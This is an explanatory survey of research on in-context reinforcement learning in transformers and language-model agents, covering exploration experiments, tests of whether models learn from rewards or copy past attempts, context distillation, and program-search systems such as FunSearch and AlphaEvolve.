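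Bauer and colleagues also tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks and compared its reward with that of a copy whose weights they had trained further on those tasks. AdA scored above 0.8 of that reward on 40% of tasks at the first attempt and on 72% at the thirteenth. The score at the 20th percentile, which reflects the harder tasks, rose from 0.04 to 0.61. AdA had at most six attempts at each task during training. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players.

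Several parts of the design turned out to matter when the researchers changed them one at a time:

- **Memory:** A plain recurrent network did not adapt. Adding attention, which lets the network look up particular past moments, recovered most of the transformer's performance.
- **Choice of tasks:** Training on tasks at the edge of the agent's ability worked much better than picking tasks at random.
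- **Scale:** Larger networks, longer memories and more training tasks all helped, especially on the harder tests. The benefit of more tasks recalls the task-diversity threshold in regression.
- **A smaller teacher:** A transformer with 265 million weights did worse than one with 23 million when both started from scratch. It did better when it first spent four billion steps learning partly from the smaller one.

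Each variant had only one training run, although the researchers report that results varied little between runs.

### Language models on simple choice problems

Neither system was a language model, and both were trained specifically to adapt. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested whether general language models explore without such training. In the main problem, the model chose among five buttons for 100 rounds, with the results so far in its prompt. One button gave a reward 60% of the time, and the others did so 40% of the time.

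GPT-4, the strongest model tested, often abandoned the best button. In 5 of 10 runs with the most basic prompt, it never pressed that button in the second half of the game. Thompson sampling, a standard method that chooses each button in proportion to the probability that it is the best, failed in this way in about 1% of runs.

A greedy agent, which always presses the button with the best average so far, failed 48% of the time. To see why, suppose it tries each button once. The best button gives no reward with probability 0.4, and at least one of the other four gives a reward with probability 1 − 0.6^4 ≈ 0.87. Both happen about 35% of the time, and the agent then never presses the best button again, because that button's average stays at zero while another's stays above zero. GPT-4 got stuck in a similar way, though it was not simply greedy. With some other prompts, the model instead pressed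 all the buttons about equally often and never settled on one.

The only combination of model, prompt and sampling setting that succeeded on the five-button problem was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a request to reason step by step, and a summary of each button's average payout. In longer runs of 200 rounds, the model never pressed the best button in the second half in 3% of runs with the summary and 12% with the raw list of results. GPT-4 could therefore explore if software summarized its past results, which is harder to arrange in tasks with thousands of possible situations.

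All these models date from 2023. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several later studies of such problems also found that models without targeted training explored unreliably.

### Llama 3.1 on Frozen Lake

In *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta with 8 billion weights, in this way. The task was Frozen Lake, a grid game in which the player has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The model receives the number of its current tile, but not the map, and chooses a direction. It earns a reward of 1 only when it reaches the goal.

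The training data came from a conventional learning algorithm on 250 maps. The researchers shuffled the attempts on each map, so there was no steady progress to imitate as there had been in Algorithm Distillation. Instead, they trained the model to estimate the value of each move:

Q(τ, a) = r + γ max_a′ Q(τ′, a′).

Here τ is the history, r is the reward for move a, τ′ is the history after that move, and γ = 0.9 makes later rewards count for less. Stepping onto the goal is worth 1, the best move one step earlier is worth 0.9, and the best move two steps earlier is worth 0.81. Stepping into a hole is worth 0.

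On 50 new maps, the trained model reached the goal in about 10% of early attempts, and its reward later rose by about 900%. The 900% figure overstates what it learned, because the software chose every move at random at first and gave the model control gradually during the first 20 attempts. The model also improved on maps larger than any in training, but by less. When the researchers changed the map without warning after 30 attempts, the model's score dropped and then recovered almost fully.

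The experiment closest to composition put two earlier paths that crossed into the context, one leading to the goal and the other to a hole. To earn the reward, the agent had to follow part of one path and then switch to the other. It did so in all five trials, which is also compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%. The value estimates suggest how it did this, since the move towards the goal is worth more at the crossing whichever path the agent arrived by. The route was a new combination of pieces from the context, but the rule for joining them came from training.

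The model was much worse at finding the goal in the first place. Without random moves at the start, it settled into poor routes. Even with them, most failures came from walking the same loop until time ran out. Rentschler and Roberts suggest crediting a move for rewards in later attempts, so that exploration is rewarded even if the current attempt fails.

### Giving early attempts credit for later success

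Suppose an agent has three attempts at a task. If it guesses, it succeeds 30% of the time and learns nothing. If it explores on the first attempt, that attempt is certain to fail, but its chance of success rises to 90% on each of the other two. Training on single attempts favours guessing, which averages 0.3 successes against 0 for exploring. Over all three attempts, guessing averages 0.9 successes and exploring averages 1.8.

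Lin and colleagues used a method they call ORBIT to train language models from Alibaba's open Qwen3 family on five games: rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. The model played each instance of a game three times with the full record in its context, and its reward was the total number of wins. A comparison model practised the same games but was rewarded for single attempts. The researchers then tested both models on two games not used in training, Maze and Mastermind, without changing the weights. The table gives success rates on the third attempt for the models with 8 billion weights.

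| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22% | 27% |
| Reward for single attempts | 45% | 21% |
| Reward over three attempts (ORBIT) | 55% | 59% |

ORBIT's success rate rose with each attempt on both games. This is good evidence that the model used its record of earlier attempts, since independent attempts would succeed equally often each time. The record is especially useful in this version of Mastermind, where the player has three guesses per attempt to find one of 120 possible codes.

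The evidence that ORBIT taught exploration is weaker. After failing a maze once, the ORBIT model visited an average of 4.69 new positions in its second attempt, compared with 4.11 for the model trained on single attempts and 1.64 for the original model. Training on single attempts was therefore enough to produce most of the increase. Lin and colleagues emphasise that the model reviewed its failures without being told to reflect, but the prompt did tell it to use information from earlier attempts.

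The version with 14 billion weights matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, on average across the two games. In the comparison of model sizes, however, the researchers reported results from the training checkpoint with the highest third-attempt success on the test games, which inflates ORBIT's results. GPT-5.2's result suggests that large commercial models had improved at such tasks since 2024, but OpenAI doesn't publish enough about its training to show whether practice at exploration caused the improvement.

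A slightly earlier method, LaMer, also credits each attempt for rewards earned in later ones, but discounts those later rewards. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had the model write a reflection after each failed attempt and trained that step too. On Minesweeper, LaMer solved 44.1% of boards in one attempt and 74.4% within three. The best model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning solved more in one attempt, 52.0%, but only 55.1% within three.

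If the ordinary model had had an independent 52% chance of solving each board on each attempt, three attempts would have raised its success rate to 89%. It gained much less because it kept failing on the same boards, and Jiang and colleagues found that ordinary training had made its play more repetitive. This complicates the comparison, since more varied attempts raise the three-attempt score even if the agent ignores its history. However, LaMer's performance did depend on what it stored. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, it solved 56.4% of boards within three attempts when it trained with only its written reflections in memory, but 34.8% when it trained with only the raw record.

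*MAGE* (2026) applies the same approach to games against a pool of opponents and bases the training reward on the final attempt.

### How far the test tasks were from the training tasks

These systems learned in training how to search for solutions, then found the particular solution through their attempts at the new task. In the key-and-door grid, for example, most test tasks used a pair of locations that appeared in no training record, but the network had been trained on records of many learners searching for such pairs. The search is therefore closer to selection, because it was learned in training, and the route it finds is closer to composition. The result is more impressive the more the new task differs from the training tasks.

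| Experiment | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Laskin and colleagues, grid | Fewer than 2,000 key-and-door pairs | Mostly new pairs |
| Bauer and colleagues | A large sample of XLand tasks | New combinations of goal and rules |
| Rentschler and Roberts | Maps 3 to 5 tiles wide and high | New maps up to 7 tiles wide and high |
| Jiang and colleagues, household tasks | Picking, examining, cleaning, heating | Cooling, placing two objects |
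| Lin and colleagues | Five games | Two other games |

In most cases, the test tasks differed only modestly from the training tasks. Bauer and colleagues rejected a test task only if its exact combination of goal and rules appeared in the training pool, so a test task could still closely resemble a training task. In LaMer's evaluation, cooling an object and putting it away is much like heating one and putting it away. LaMer succeeded at the cooling task 81.0% of the time, compared with 58.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning. On the task of placing two objects, the success rates were 50.2% and 36.0%.

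Laskin and colleagues tested more cleanly whether a network had learned a procedure or memorised an answer. They trained networks on a ten-button problem in which the rewards were usually under odd-numbered buttons, then tested them with the rewards usually under even-numbered ones. A network that had learned to prefer odd buttons would do badly. The Algorithm Distillation network did almost as well as the standard exploration method it had imitated. A network trained directly for reward over many attempts did well with the original arrangement but poorly with the reversed one. Because the buttons and rules stayed the same, the test shows that the procedure still works when the rewards move, but not that it would work on a different kind of problem.

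The games in the ORBIT experiment differ more from one another, but Mastermind closely resembles Wordle, one of the training games. In both, the player guesses a hidden sequence and learns how many symbols are right and how many are in the wrong place, although Wordle also marks which ones. Qwen3's earlier training data very probably included text about Mastermind and mazes. ORBIT's lead over single-attempt training was 38 percentage points on Mastermind and 10 on Maze, which does not closely resemble any training game. That pattern would fit a procedure that transfers best to similar tasks, but two games are too few to establish it. Moeini and colleagues consider it an open problem why newer agents generalise further than the early ones.

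## Language-model agents that reread their own past attempts

ORBIT and LaMer trained language models to use a record of their earlier attempts. Developers can also give an ordinary model such a record, using software that pastes its earlier attempts and their scores into the prompt and asks for another attempt. Scores often rise over successive attempts, but researchers disagree about why. The model may be doing in-context reinforcement learning, using the scores as rewards to work out which actions to repeat. Or it may treat the attempts as examples, in which case the scores would hardly matter. An agent that learns from rewards could gradually move towards behaviour nobody has shown it, while one that imitates its own record will probably stay closer to what it already does.

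### The evidence for learning from rewards

In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) had models sort questions into categories. In one task, the model reads a customer's message to a bank and names which of 77 requests it expresses, without being given a list of them. The software then adds to the record the message, the guess and a sentence on whether the guess was right, and moves on to the next message.

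When the record contained every guess, right or wrong, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights fell from 17.2% to 10.4%. The researchers then kept only the correct guesses and gave each one a 10% chance of appearing in each prompt. The random selection varied the prompts, which led the model to try more categories. Llama's accuracy rose to 66.0%, and the accuracy of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights rose from 6.2% to 72.2%.

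In a harder version, the researchers replaced the category names with arbitrary numbered labels. On a task with 150 categories, Llama's accuracy rose from 0.8%, about chance, to 27.6%. It did not improve without rewards. Training can't have taught the model what the numbers stood for, so it must have learned this from the rewarded guesses.

However, much of the learning in these runs came from the software, which deleted the wrong guesses. The model therefore saw a growing list of correct examples, as it would in an ordinary prompt. Runs that kept the wrong guesses show more clearly what the model itself did with the rewards. The table gives Llama's final accuracy on the bank messages when each prompt contained a random selection of past guesses. Its accuracy started at 17.2%.

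| What the record contained | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct guesses only | 66.0% |
| All guesses, correctly marked right or wrong | 45.8% |
| All guesses, unmarked | 30.8% |
| All guesses, marks reversed | 28.2% |

Without rewards, the model's score rose from 17.2% to 30.8%, which is not negligible, although Monea and colleagues call it that. Adding correct marks raised the score by another 15 percentage points, so the model did use them. Deleting the wrong guesses raised it by 20 more.

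In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) make the broader claim that reinforcement learning emerges in language models during use. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) works. GPT-4.1 wrote a solution in steps, and a second copy with a different prompt rated each step from 0 to 3 for how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24. Each new prompt included the earlier attempts and their ratings. The researchers alternately instructed GPT-4.1 to try something different from all earlier attempts and to give its best answer in light of the highest-rated ones.

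After 50 attempts, the model had solved 90% of the problems at least once, compared with 49% for independent attempts. The comparison is fair because the researchers used the true answers to pick out any correct independent attempt. The record clearly helped, but the instruction to avoid earlier answers would by itself make the attempts more varied, so Song and colleagues tested that instruction without ratings. It did significantly worse. Results also dropped when they set every rating to zero. The ratings came from the same model, so they added only its judgement of its own steps and no outside information.

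In another experiment, the reward did contain outside information. The model had to write the abstracts of papers published after its training ended, and it was scored on how much of the real wording it reproduced. Its scores kept rising over 200 attempts, while those from independent sampling and written self-criticism soon levelled off. The researchers also examined attention heads (the parts of a model that look up earlier text) in a Qwen model, and found that 29% of them attended differently to high-reward and low-reward responses. So the reward affects which text the network attends to, though this doesn't show that the effect improves the next attempt.

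### Changing the rewards while keeping the attempts

*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the reward directly by altering it. The agent, Qwen-3.5 with 9 billion weights, worked on 40 tasks from each of three sets. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ contain short Python problems, and the reward is the share of tests the program passes. ScienceWorld simulates school science experiments in text, and each attempt takes many actions. The agent began each task with an empty record and made 50 attempts at each Python problem and 10 at each experiment.

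The record showed the true reward, a reversed reward, a random reward or no reward. When the reward was reversed, a program that passed 90% of its tests was listed with a score of 10%. If the agent were doing reinforcement learning, the reversed scores should have made it perform worse than an agent with no record.

With true rewards, the agent clearly outperformed independent attempts from a blank history on all three sets. Random or missing rewards worked about as well as true ones. Reversed rewards worked slightly worse on the Python problems, but still far better than a blank history.

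The confidence intervals do not rule out an effect. On HumanEval+, for example, scores were 0.037 higher with true rewards than with missing ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% interval runs from −0.056 to 0.130, so a benefit of ten percentage points is compatible with the result. Kwon and colleagues therefore say only that they could not distinguish the conditions, without claiming to have proved that the effect is zero.

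In that experiment, the attempts could differ between conditions because each new attempt depended on the record so far. The researchers therefore ran a second version in which they drew five independent attempts at each problem and showed the model the same five under every condition. Six models each worked on 30 problems from each Python set, giving 360 model-problem pairs. The researchers counted an improvement over a blank history as depending on the reward only if true rewards also beat both random and reversed rewards.

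| Model | No improvement | Improved regardless of reward | Improvement depended on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 41 | 17 | 2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23 | 35 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 21 | 37 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28 | 28 | 4 |
| All six | 213 | 133 | 14 |

Only 14 of the 147 improvements depended on the reward, but this way of counting probably understates how useful the reward was. Ties went into the middle column, so a problem that a model solved every time with any record counted as improving regardless of reward, even though no reward could have raised the score further. The counts also ignore the size of each improvement, so they can't show that the fixed record helped on average. When the record accumulated, about half of the improvements on MBPP+ depended on the reward by the same definition. If the three kinds of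 reward were equivalent and never tied, chance alone would give a third or more.

### How much the model copies

Kwon and colleagues also measured how showing a program affected the chance that the model would write it again. They built a record M of ten attempts at a problem q, picked one program τ* from it, and calculated its probability with and without τ* in the record:

ΔLOO(τ*) = log π_θ(τ* | q, M) − log π_θ(τ* | q, M without τ*).

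LOO stands for "leave one out", and the researchers averaged the logarithms over the tokens in the program. A positive value means that seeing the program makes the model more likely to reproduce it. For the lowest-scoring program in the record, the value was 0.416 without any rewards. This makes each token about e^0.416 ≈ 1.5 times as likely on average, and a 20-token program about 4,100 times as likely. For the highest-scoring program, the value was only 0.162. Seeing a good program may increase its probability less because the model was already fairly likely to write it.

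Rewards changed these values in the direction reinforcement learning would predict. Adding true rewards lowered the value for the worst program to 0.360 and raised it for the best one to 0.173. Labelling the worst program as the best raised its value to 0.474. These changes were much smaller than the effect of showing the program. Kwon and colleagues put the effect of the reward at about 14% of that effect, using the largest change from the version without rewards, which was 0.058. The figure is about 27% if we instead use the difference between calling the worst program bad and calling it good, which is 0.114.

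The researchers then drew 500 programs under each condition and counted how many had the same structure as a program in the record.

| What the prompt contained | Programs that matched one in the record |
|---|---|
| The problem only | 16.3% |
| Ten attempts without rewards | 34.3% |
| Ten attempts with true rewards | 30.5% |
| Ten attempts, all marked as failures | about 27% |
| Ten attempts and an instruction to try something different | about 30% |
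| A written summary in place of the attempts | about 12% |
| Attempts at a different problem | about 13% |

An agent that stores its failures to avoid them may repeat them more often. The model wrote the worst program 0.7% of the time with a blank history and 2.5% of the time after seeing that program and its low score. Giving the model a summary prevented this effect.

Copying can't be the whole reason that scores rose in the main experiment, because the record consisted of the model's own attempts, and copying them regardless of quality would not have raised the average score. The model must have copied the better programs more often or revised the programs in the record. Some results suggest that it copied the better ones more often. When true rewards were shown, moving the best program to the end of the record raised its share of the output from 3.0% to at least 13%, while moving the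 worst program there hardly changed its share.

Reasoning may also help the model use rewards. When it wrote a short thought before answering, it reproduced the best program 5.7% of the time and the worst program 1.3% of the time, compared with 3.0% and 2.5% without the thought. This fits what Monea and colleagues suggest, that models may learn from mistakes only when they reason about them explicitly. However, the two GPT-5 models reasoned before answering in the fixed-record test, and only 4 of their 120 pairs showed an improvement that depended on the reward.

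### Corrupted and irrelevant attempts

If the model learns from what its past attempts did, damaging those attempts should make them less useful. Kwon and colleagues tested this by reordering the middle lines of programs, splicing together lines from two attempts, or inserting a stray token that caused a syntax error. They also made the first two changes to action records in ScienceWorld. For comparison, they filled the record with attempts at other tasks and with random material.

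| Record | MBPP+ | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own history | 0.245 | −42.2 |
| Middle steps reordered | 0.243 | −38.6 |
| Two attempts spliced | 0.251 | −39.7 |
| Stray token inserted | 0.242 | not tested |
| Attempts at another task | 0.122 | −43.0 |
| Random tokens or actions | 0.102 | −68.2 |

The ScienceWorld averages are negative because an agent can lose 100 points for a serious mistake. On both sets, damaged attempts worked about as well as intact ones. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the record has to contain real attempts at the current task, but that the model relies on their surface form rather than their meaning.

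The Python scores support the point about relevance, but the ScienceWorld scores don't, since attempts at another task did about as well there as the agent's own history. Kwon and colleagues note that ScienceWorld tasks share many of their actions and states. The point about meaning is also overstated. A program with its lines in the wrong order still has the right function name and most of the expressions it needs, and a person could learn a good deal from it. The experiment shows only that an attempt doesn't have to work to be useful. It also didn't include a run without any record, so it can't show which records helped and which did harm.

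### When the reward matters

A reward can improve an agent a good deal even if the model itself makes little use of it, because software can use the reward to choose which past attempts the model sees. When Monea and colleagues got their best results, the software had used the rewards to choose which guesses to show the model. Kwon and colleagues likewise found that keeping the highest-scoring attempts worked better than keeping the lowest-scoring ones. The results on rewards therefore conflict less than they seem to.

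Rewards probably help more when the model can't judge its attempts without them. A model trained on Python can often detect errors in a program, so a low score adds little, but only the reward can show that an arbitrary numbered label is wrong. This would explain why rewards mattered for the labels and the unseen abstracts but hardly at all for the Python problems. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully examine tasks in which the reward conflicts with the model's existing preferences.

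The explanation fits the Game of 24 less well, since GPT-4.1 produced the ratings there itself and removing them still lowered performance. The comparison is inexact, though, because setting every rating to zero labels all the model's steps as hopeless, while leaving the ratings out lets the model judge the steps itself. The models and instructions also differed.

The findings of Kwon and colleagues also cover a limited range of models and tasks. They tested open models with 4 to 9 billion weights and mid-range commercial ones, and measured copying in only one model. Stronger models may make more use of rewards. Monea and colleagues found that accuracy on the bank messages after learning rose from 36.4% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 79.4% for the largest, though with the wrong guesses removed. Models trained for adaptation, such as ORBIT's, may also behave differently. All 360 pairs involve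 writing a whole program in one action, so they provide little evidence about strategies in which later steps depend on earlier results.

### Learning across a stream of related tasks

The agents in those experiments kept retrying the same problem. A deployed agent more often gets a new task in a familiar setting, such as another bug in the same codebase. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, tested this with Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks in four environments. The agent took the tasks in each environment one after another:

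1. It made 16 separate attempts at a new task with the same context and weights. The share that succeeded was its score for the task.
2. Only after scoring did the software add attempts to the context, update the weights, or do both.
3. The agent tried the same task again for one or two more rounds, which gave it more experience but did not affect the score.
4. It moved on to the next task with whatever it had kept.

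The software scores each task before the agent learns from it, so the agent can't earn credit by repeating an answer to the same task, and any gain has to come from earlier tasks. The researchers ran each stream in five random orders.

The four environments were the code of xarray, a Python library, with 22 reported bugs to fix; AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, with 21 file-management tasks; ScienceWorld, with 22 measurement tasks; and a financial database, with 44 faulty queries to repair. The AppWorld tasks come from only seven templates with three variants each, so the agent's record often contained a task very similar to the current one.

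The software kept whole attempts, including the environment's responses and the final outcome, up to about 76,000 tokens. The researchers compared two rules for admitting attempts. One kept the highest-scoring attempt from each round, even if it had failed, and the other kept at most one successful attempt per task. They tested each rule with two ways of handling a full context, which were to drop the oldest attempts or to stop admitting new ones. All four combinations raised average success, from 28.8% to between 43.5% and 49.4%. The best one kept only successes and stopped admitting attempts when the context was full.

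They also tried two ways of changing the weights. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, compares each attempt's reward with the average for its round and makes the above-average attempts more likely. Self-distillation trains the model to match the predictions of a copy that has also seen a successful attempt or the feedback on a failed one. The table gives success rates in per cent, using the best rule for the context.

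| Method | xarray | AppWorld | ScienceWorld | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Self-distillation only | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO only | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Retained attempts only | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Retained attempts and self-distillation | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Retained attempts and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

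Retaining past attempts produced a large and consistent gain. With either rule that kept only successes, the agent beat its unadapted version in all 20 combinations of environment and task order. The additional gain from GRPO is less certain under the best context rule. GRPO added 2.2 percentage points, with standard errors of about one point on each average, and helped in only 13 or 14 of the 20 combinations. The evidence for GRPO was much stronger when the agent also kept failed attempts and stopped adding new ones once the context was full. Under that rule, GRPO added 6.3 points and helped in all 20 combinations.

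The agent needed little experience to improve. On xarray, when the context included failed attempts as well as successful ones, it filled up after about three tasks and then stayed fixed. The agent's success rate over the whole stream was still 35.6%, compared with 13.4% without adaptation.

### Fewer lookups and fewer checks

Mirtaheri and colleagues found from traces of the agent's actions that, when it had access to its past attempts, it searched the xarray code less often, surveyed its surroundings less often in ScienceWorld, and almost stopped consulting the AppWorld documentation. Its attempts also became shorter, even among the successful ones. These changes are consistent with the agent reusing what it had already learned about its environment.

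The agent also became better at finishing on time. In one xarray task, the unadapted agent wrote its fix on turn 30 and was still testing it when it reached the 40-turn limit. With retained attempts, the agent wrote a fix on turn 28, passed the relevant tests on turn 30 and submitted on turn 32.

However, the agent also began to skip checks that only the current task could justify. In the database environment, it increasingly submitted a repaired query without running one first. In an AppWorld task, it had to split a $119 electricity bill among four people, or $29.75 each. In one attempt, it requested $31.25 from each roommate and submitted without reviewing the requests. The wrong amount is a quarter of $125, so the agent may have carried a figure over from an earlier bill, but the published trace doesn't show where it came from. The agent succeeded in 10 of its 16 attempts at this task.

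Adding GRPO restored many of these checks while lookups stayed low. The agent with retained attempts and GRPO solved the electricity task in all 16 attempts, and in the one attempt shown, it read back its payment requests before submitting. It also reran tests more often after changing the xarray code. GRPO rewards success on the current task, which may correct habits that the record encourages. However, the researchers did not force or block the checks to see whether they caused the higher success rates.

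An agent can pass a task with a wrong measurement, so success rates don't show whether it measured correctly. One ScienceWorld task asked the agent to find the melting point of chocolate and choose a box according to whether it was above −10°C. In the attempts shown, the agent with retained attempts got a reading of 54°C, the one also trained with GRPO got 161°C, and both passed. At least one of those readings can't be the melting point, but any reading above −10°C leads to the correct box.

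### Reuse, imitation and new strategies

Kwon and colleagues used the same 9-billion-weight model as Mirtaheri and colleagues, and both groups worked with ScienceWorld. Attempts at other tasks were of little or no use in Kwon and colleagues' study but produced most of the gain in Mirtaheri and colleagues' study. These results need not conflict, because the short Python problems that Kwon and colleagues used have little in common with one another, while Mirtaheri and colleagues chose tasks that share an environment. Mirtaheri and colleagues also never reversed or removed the rewards, so their gains are compatible with the view that a model uses its attempts as examples.

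The traces are good evidence that the agent reuses knowledge. An agent that has read AppWorld's documentation in an earlier attempt doesn't need to read it again, even if it doesn't copy a whole solution. But some of the gain may not come from knowledge of the environment. When the researchers gave an agent records from any of the other three environments, its success on xarray rose. Those records contain nothing about xarray, but they do show an agent finishing in time, which the unadapted agent often failed to do. If that explains the gain, it would be selection. The same kind of transfer lowered success in AppWorld, and the test covered only one task order.

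The strongest evidence for imitation comes from the copying measurements, where seeing a program was enough to make the model reproduce it more often. The stream results probably involve some imitation too, especially in AppWorld, where the model can use an earlier variant of a task as a template.

Neither study establishes that an agent produced a new strategy by combining steps it already knew. A shorter AppWorld attempt may join such steps in a new order, but the researchers did not check whether that order already appeared in the record or in training. A task that requires a held-out combination of two procedures would test this. Running the task with true, random and reversed rewards would also show whether the rewards helped the agent find the combination.

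### Moving the gains into the weights

An agent that improves only through its context loses the improvement when the record is gone. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested this by removing either the retained attempts or the GRPO updates from agents that had both. One agent succeeded in 43.8% of its xarray attempts with both, 32.1% with only its updated weights and 23.6% with only its record. In AppWorld, by contrast, agents without their records did worse than the original model. The agents had already seen the tasks used in these tests, so the results measure what the agents retained and not how well it generalises.

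Context distillation is a way to transfer such gains deliberately. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) describes using one copy of the model, which can see the record, as a teacher and another copy, which can't, as a student. Training makes the student's behaviour match the teacher's. If this works, the student acts from a blank history as it would have acted with the record.

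*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) measures how much of the gain from having experience in context is kept by Experience Distillation. The tests used 749 software-engineering tasks and six tasks from TaleSuite, a collection of text games. The retained share is the distilled model's improvement over a blank history, divided by the improvement with the experience in context. For the software tasks, this is (51.4 − 5.3) / (76.4 − 5.3), or 64.8%.

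| Method | Software tasks solved in one attempt | TaleSuite score | Gain retained, software | Gain retained, TaleSuite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience in context | 76.4% | 45.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Experience Distillation | 51.4% | 43.8 | 64.8% | 93.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the attempts | 8.0% | 17.8 | 3.8% | −2.6% |
| Blank history | 5.3% | 18.5 | 0% | 0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same attempts kept almost nothing of what the context provided, probably because it teaches the model to repeat what it did while still searching, whereas distillation is meant to teach what it would do after reading about that search. These figures are not comparable with those from the task streams because the experience here was specific to the tested tasks. They show that weights can hold much of what a context provided, but not that the agent would do better on new tasks.

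*Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) applies a similar idea to lessons from failed attempts. Training removes the lesson from the context and teaches the model to take the corrected action given only the original history. The paper reports a higher pass@k on long tasks, where reinforcement learning on outcomes added little to the base model. If this result holds up, distillation could raise the probability of strategies that ordinary reinforcement learning rarely reaches.

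How well distillation works depends on who writes the training examples. In off-policy distillation, the student learns from text the teacher wrote while it could see the record. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempts and the teacher corrects its predictions along the way. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* reports that when every sampled attempt by the student failed, off-policy distillation still improved it a good deal, while on-policy distillation improved it only marginally. If the student almost never starts on a strategy, the teacher has almost nothing to correct, so on-policy distillation is weakest for strategies that are rare without the record.

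## Searching for better mathematical constructions with a fixed model

A model that sorted bank messages learned more when software deleted its wrong guesses than when it kept them and marked them as wrong. Some systems for mathematical research go much further in selecting which past attempts the model sees. A model with fixed weights writes programs, a verifier (an ordinary program) runs and scores them, and an archive of scored programs determines what the model sees next. Since 2023, such systems have beaten the best published constructions on several open problems.

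### FunSearch and the cap set problem

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind. Its model, Codey, had learned to write code but had no further training on the problems in the study. Each round goes like this:

1. The software draws two programs from the archive, favouring short ones with high scores.
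2. It puts them in a prompt with the lower-scoring one first, labels them version 0 and version 1, and adds the empty heading of version 2.
3. The model fills in version 2.
4. The verifier runs the new program. It discards programs that crash, take too long or give invalid output, and the rest go into the archive with their scores.

The results took on the order of a million samples from the model. The model's context contains only the two chosen programs and some fixed code, not its failed attempts or the rest of the archive. The archive is divided into separate populations called islands. Every four hours, the software empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the top program from a surviving island. This keeps the archive from filling up with variants of one decent program that small changes can't improve.

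The cap set problem concerns strings of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different strings form a line if their digits add up to a multiple of 3 in every position, as 01, 12 and 20 do. A cap set is a collection of strings that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one. Mathematicians know the answer only up to n = 6.

For n = 8, Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote a simple algorithm that repeatedly adds the highest-priority string that doesn't complete a line. The model wrote only the function that assigns priorities, and each function was scored by the size of the cap set it produced. The starting function gave every string the same priority. If the algorithm breaks ties in numerical order, this function produces the 256 strings that contain no 2.

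The best function that FunSearch found produced a cap set of 512 strings, larger than any known before. The priority the function gives a string depends partly on whether the string has the same digit at matching distances from its two ends. The researchers simplified the code by hand until they had an explicit description of the set. Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512, so ten runs would have had about a 75% chance of missing it.

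The set's validity is easy to check. For any two strings, exactly one third string completes a line with them, so a computer only has to go through 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third string is missing from the set. The argument that the set is new is also unusually strong, even without a search of the training data, because the model can't have copied the whole set from the literature if the literature doesn't contain it. The model could still have copied parts of it. Tests for symmetry are common in published code, and some properties of the new set resemble those of a known cap set in six dimensions, so the set is a good candidate for composition.

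FunSearch also found rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. It started from "best fit", which puts each item in the fullest bin that can take it. Several of the rules it found do this only when the fit is very tight, and otherwise choose a bin that leaves more room for later items. On one test with 5,000 items, best fit used 3.98% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while a rule FunSearch found used 0.68% more. The evidence that the rules are new is weaker here, because the comparison covers only two standard rules.

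### AlphaEvolve and Erdős's minimum overlap problem

AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's 2025 successor to FunSearch, uses the same basic loop. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how a language model makes variants of the better programs in a population and a verifier, usually supplied by the user, measures their fitness. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the archive balances scores against diversity in features such as program length and complexity.

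One of AlphaEvolve's results concerns a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955. The problem is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size, A and B, so that no difference a − b, with a from A and b from B, occurs more often than it has to. Each integer k has a count, which is the number of pairs with a − b = k, and the aim is to make the largest count as small as possible. For the numbers 1 to 4, the split {1, 2} and {3, 4} has a largest count of 2, because the difference −2 occurs twice. The split {1, 4} and {2, 3} has a largest count of 1, because its four differences are all distinct.

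As n grows, the lowest achievable count divided by n approaches a constant whose exact value nobody knows. A function that describes how densely A fills each part of the range gives an upper bound on this constant, and the goal is to find functions that give a smaller bound. The best human bound was 0.380927, which AlphaEvolve lowered to 0.380924.

### Updating the weights during the search

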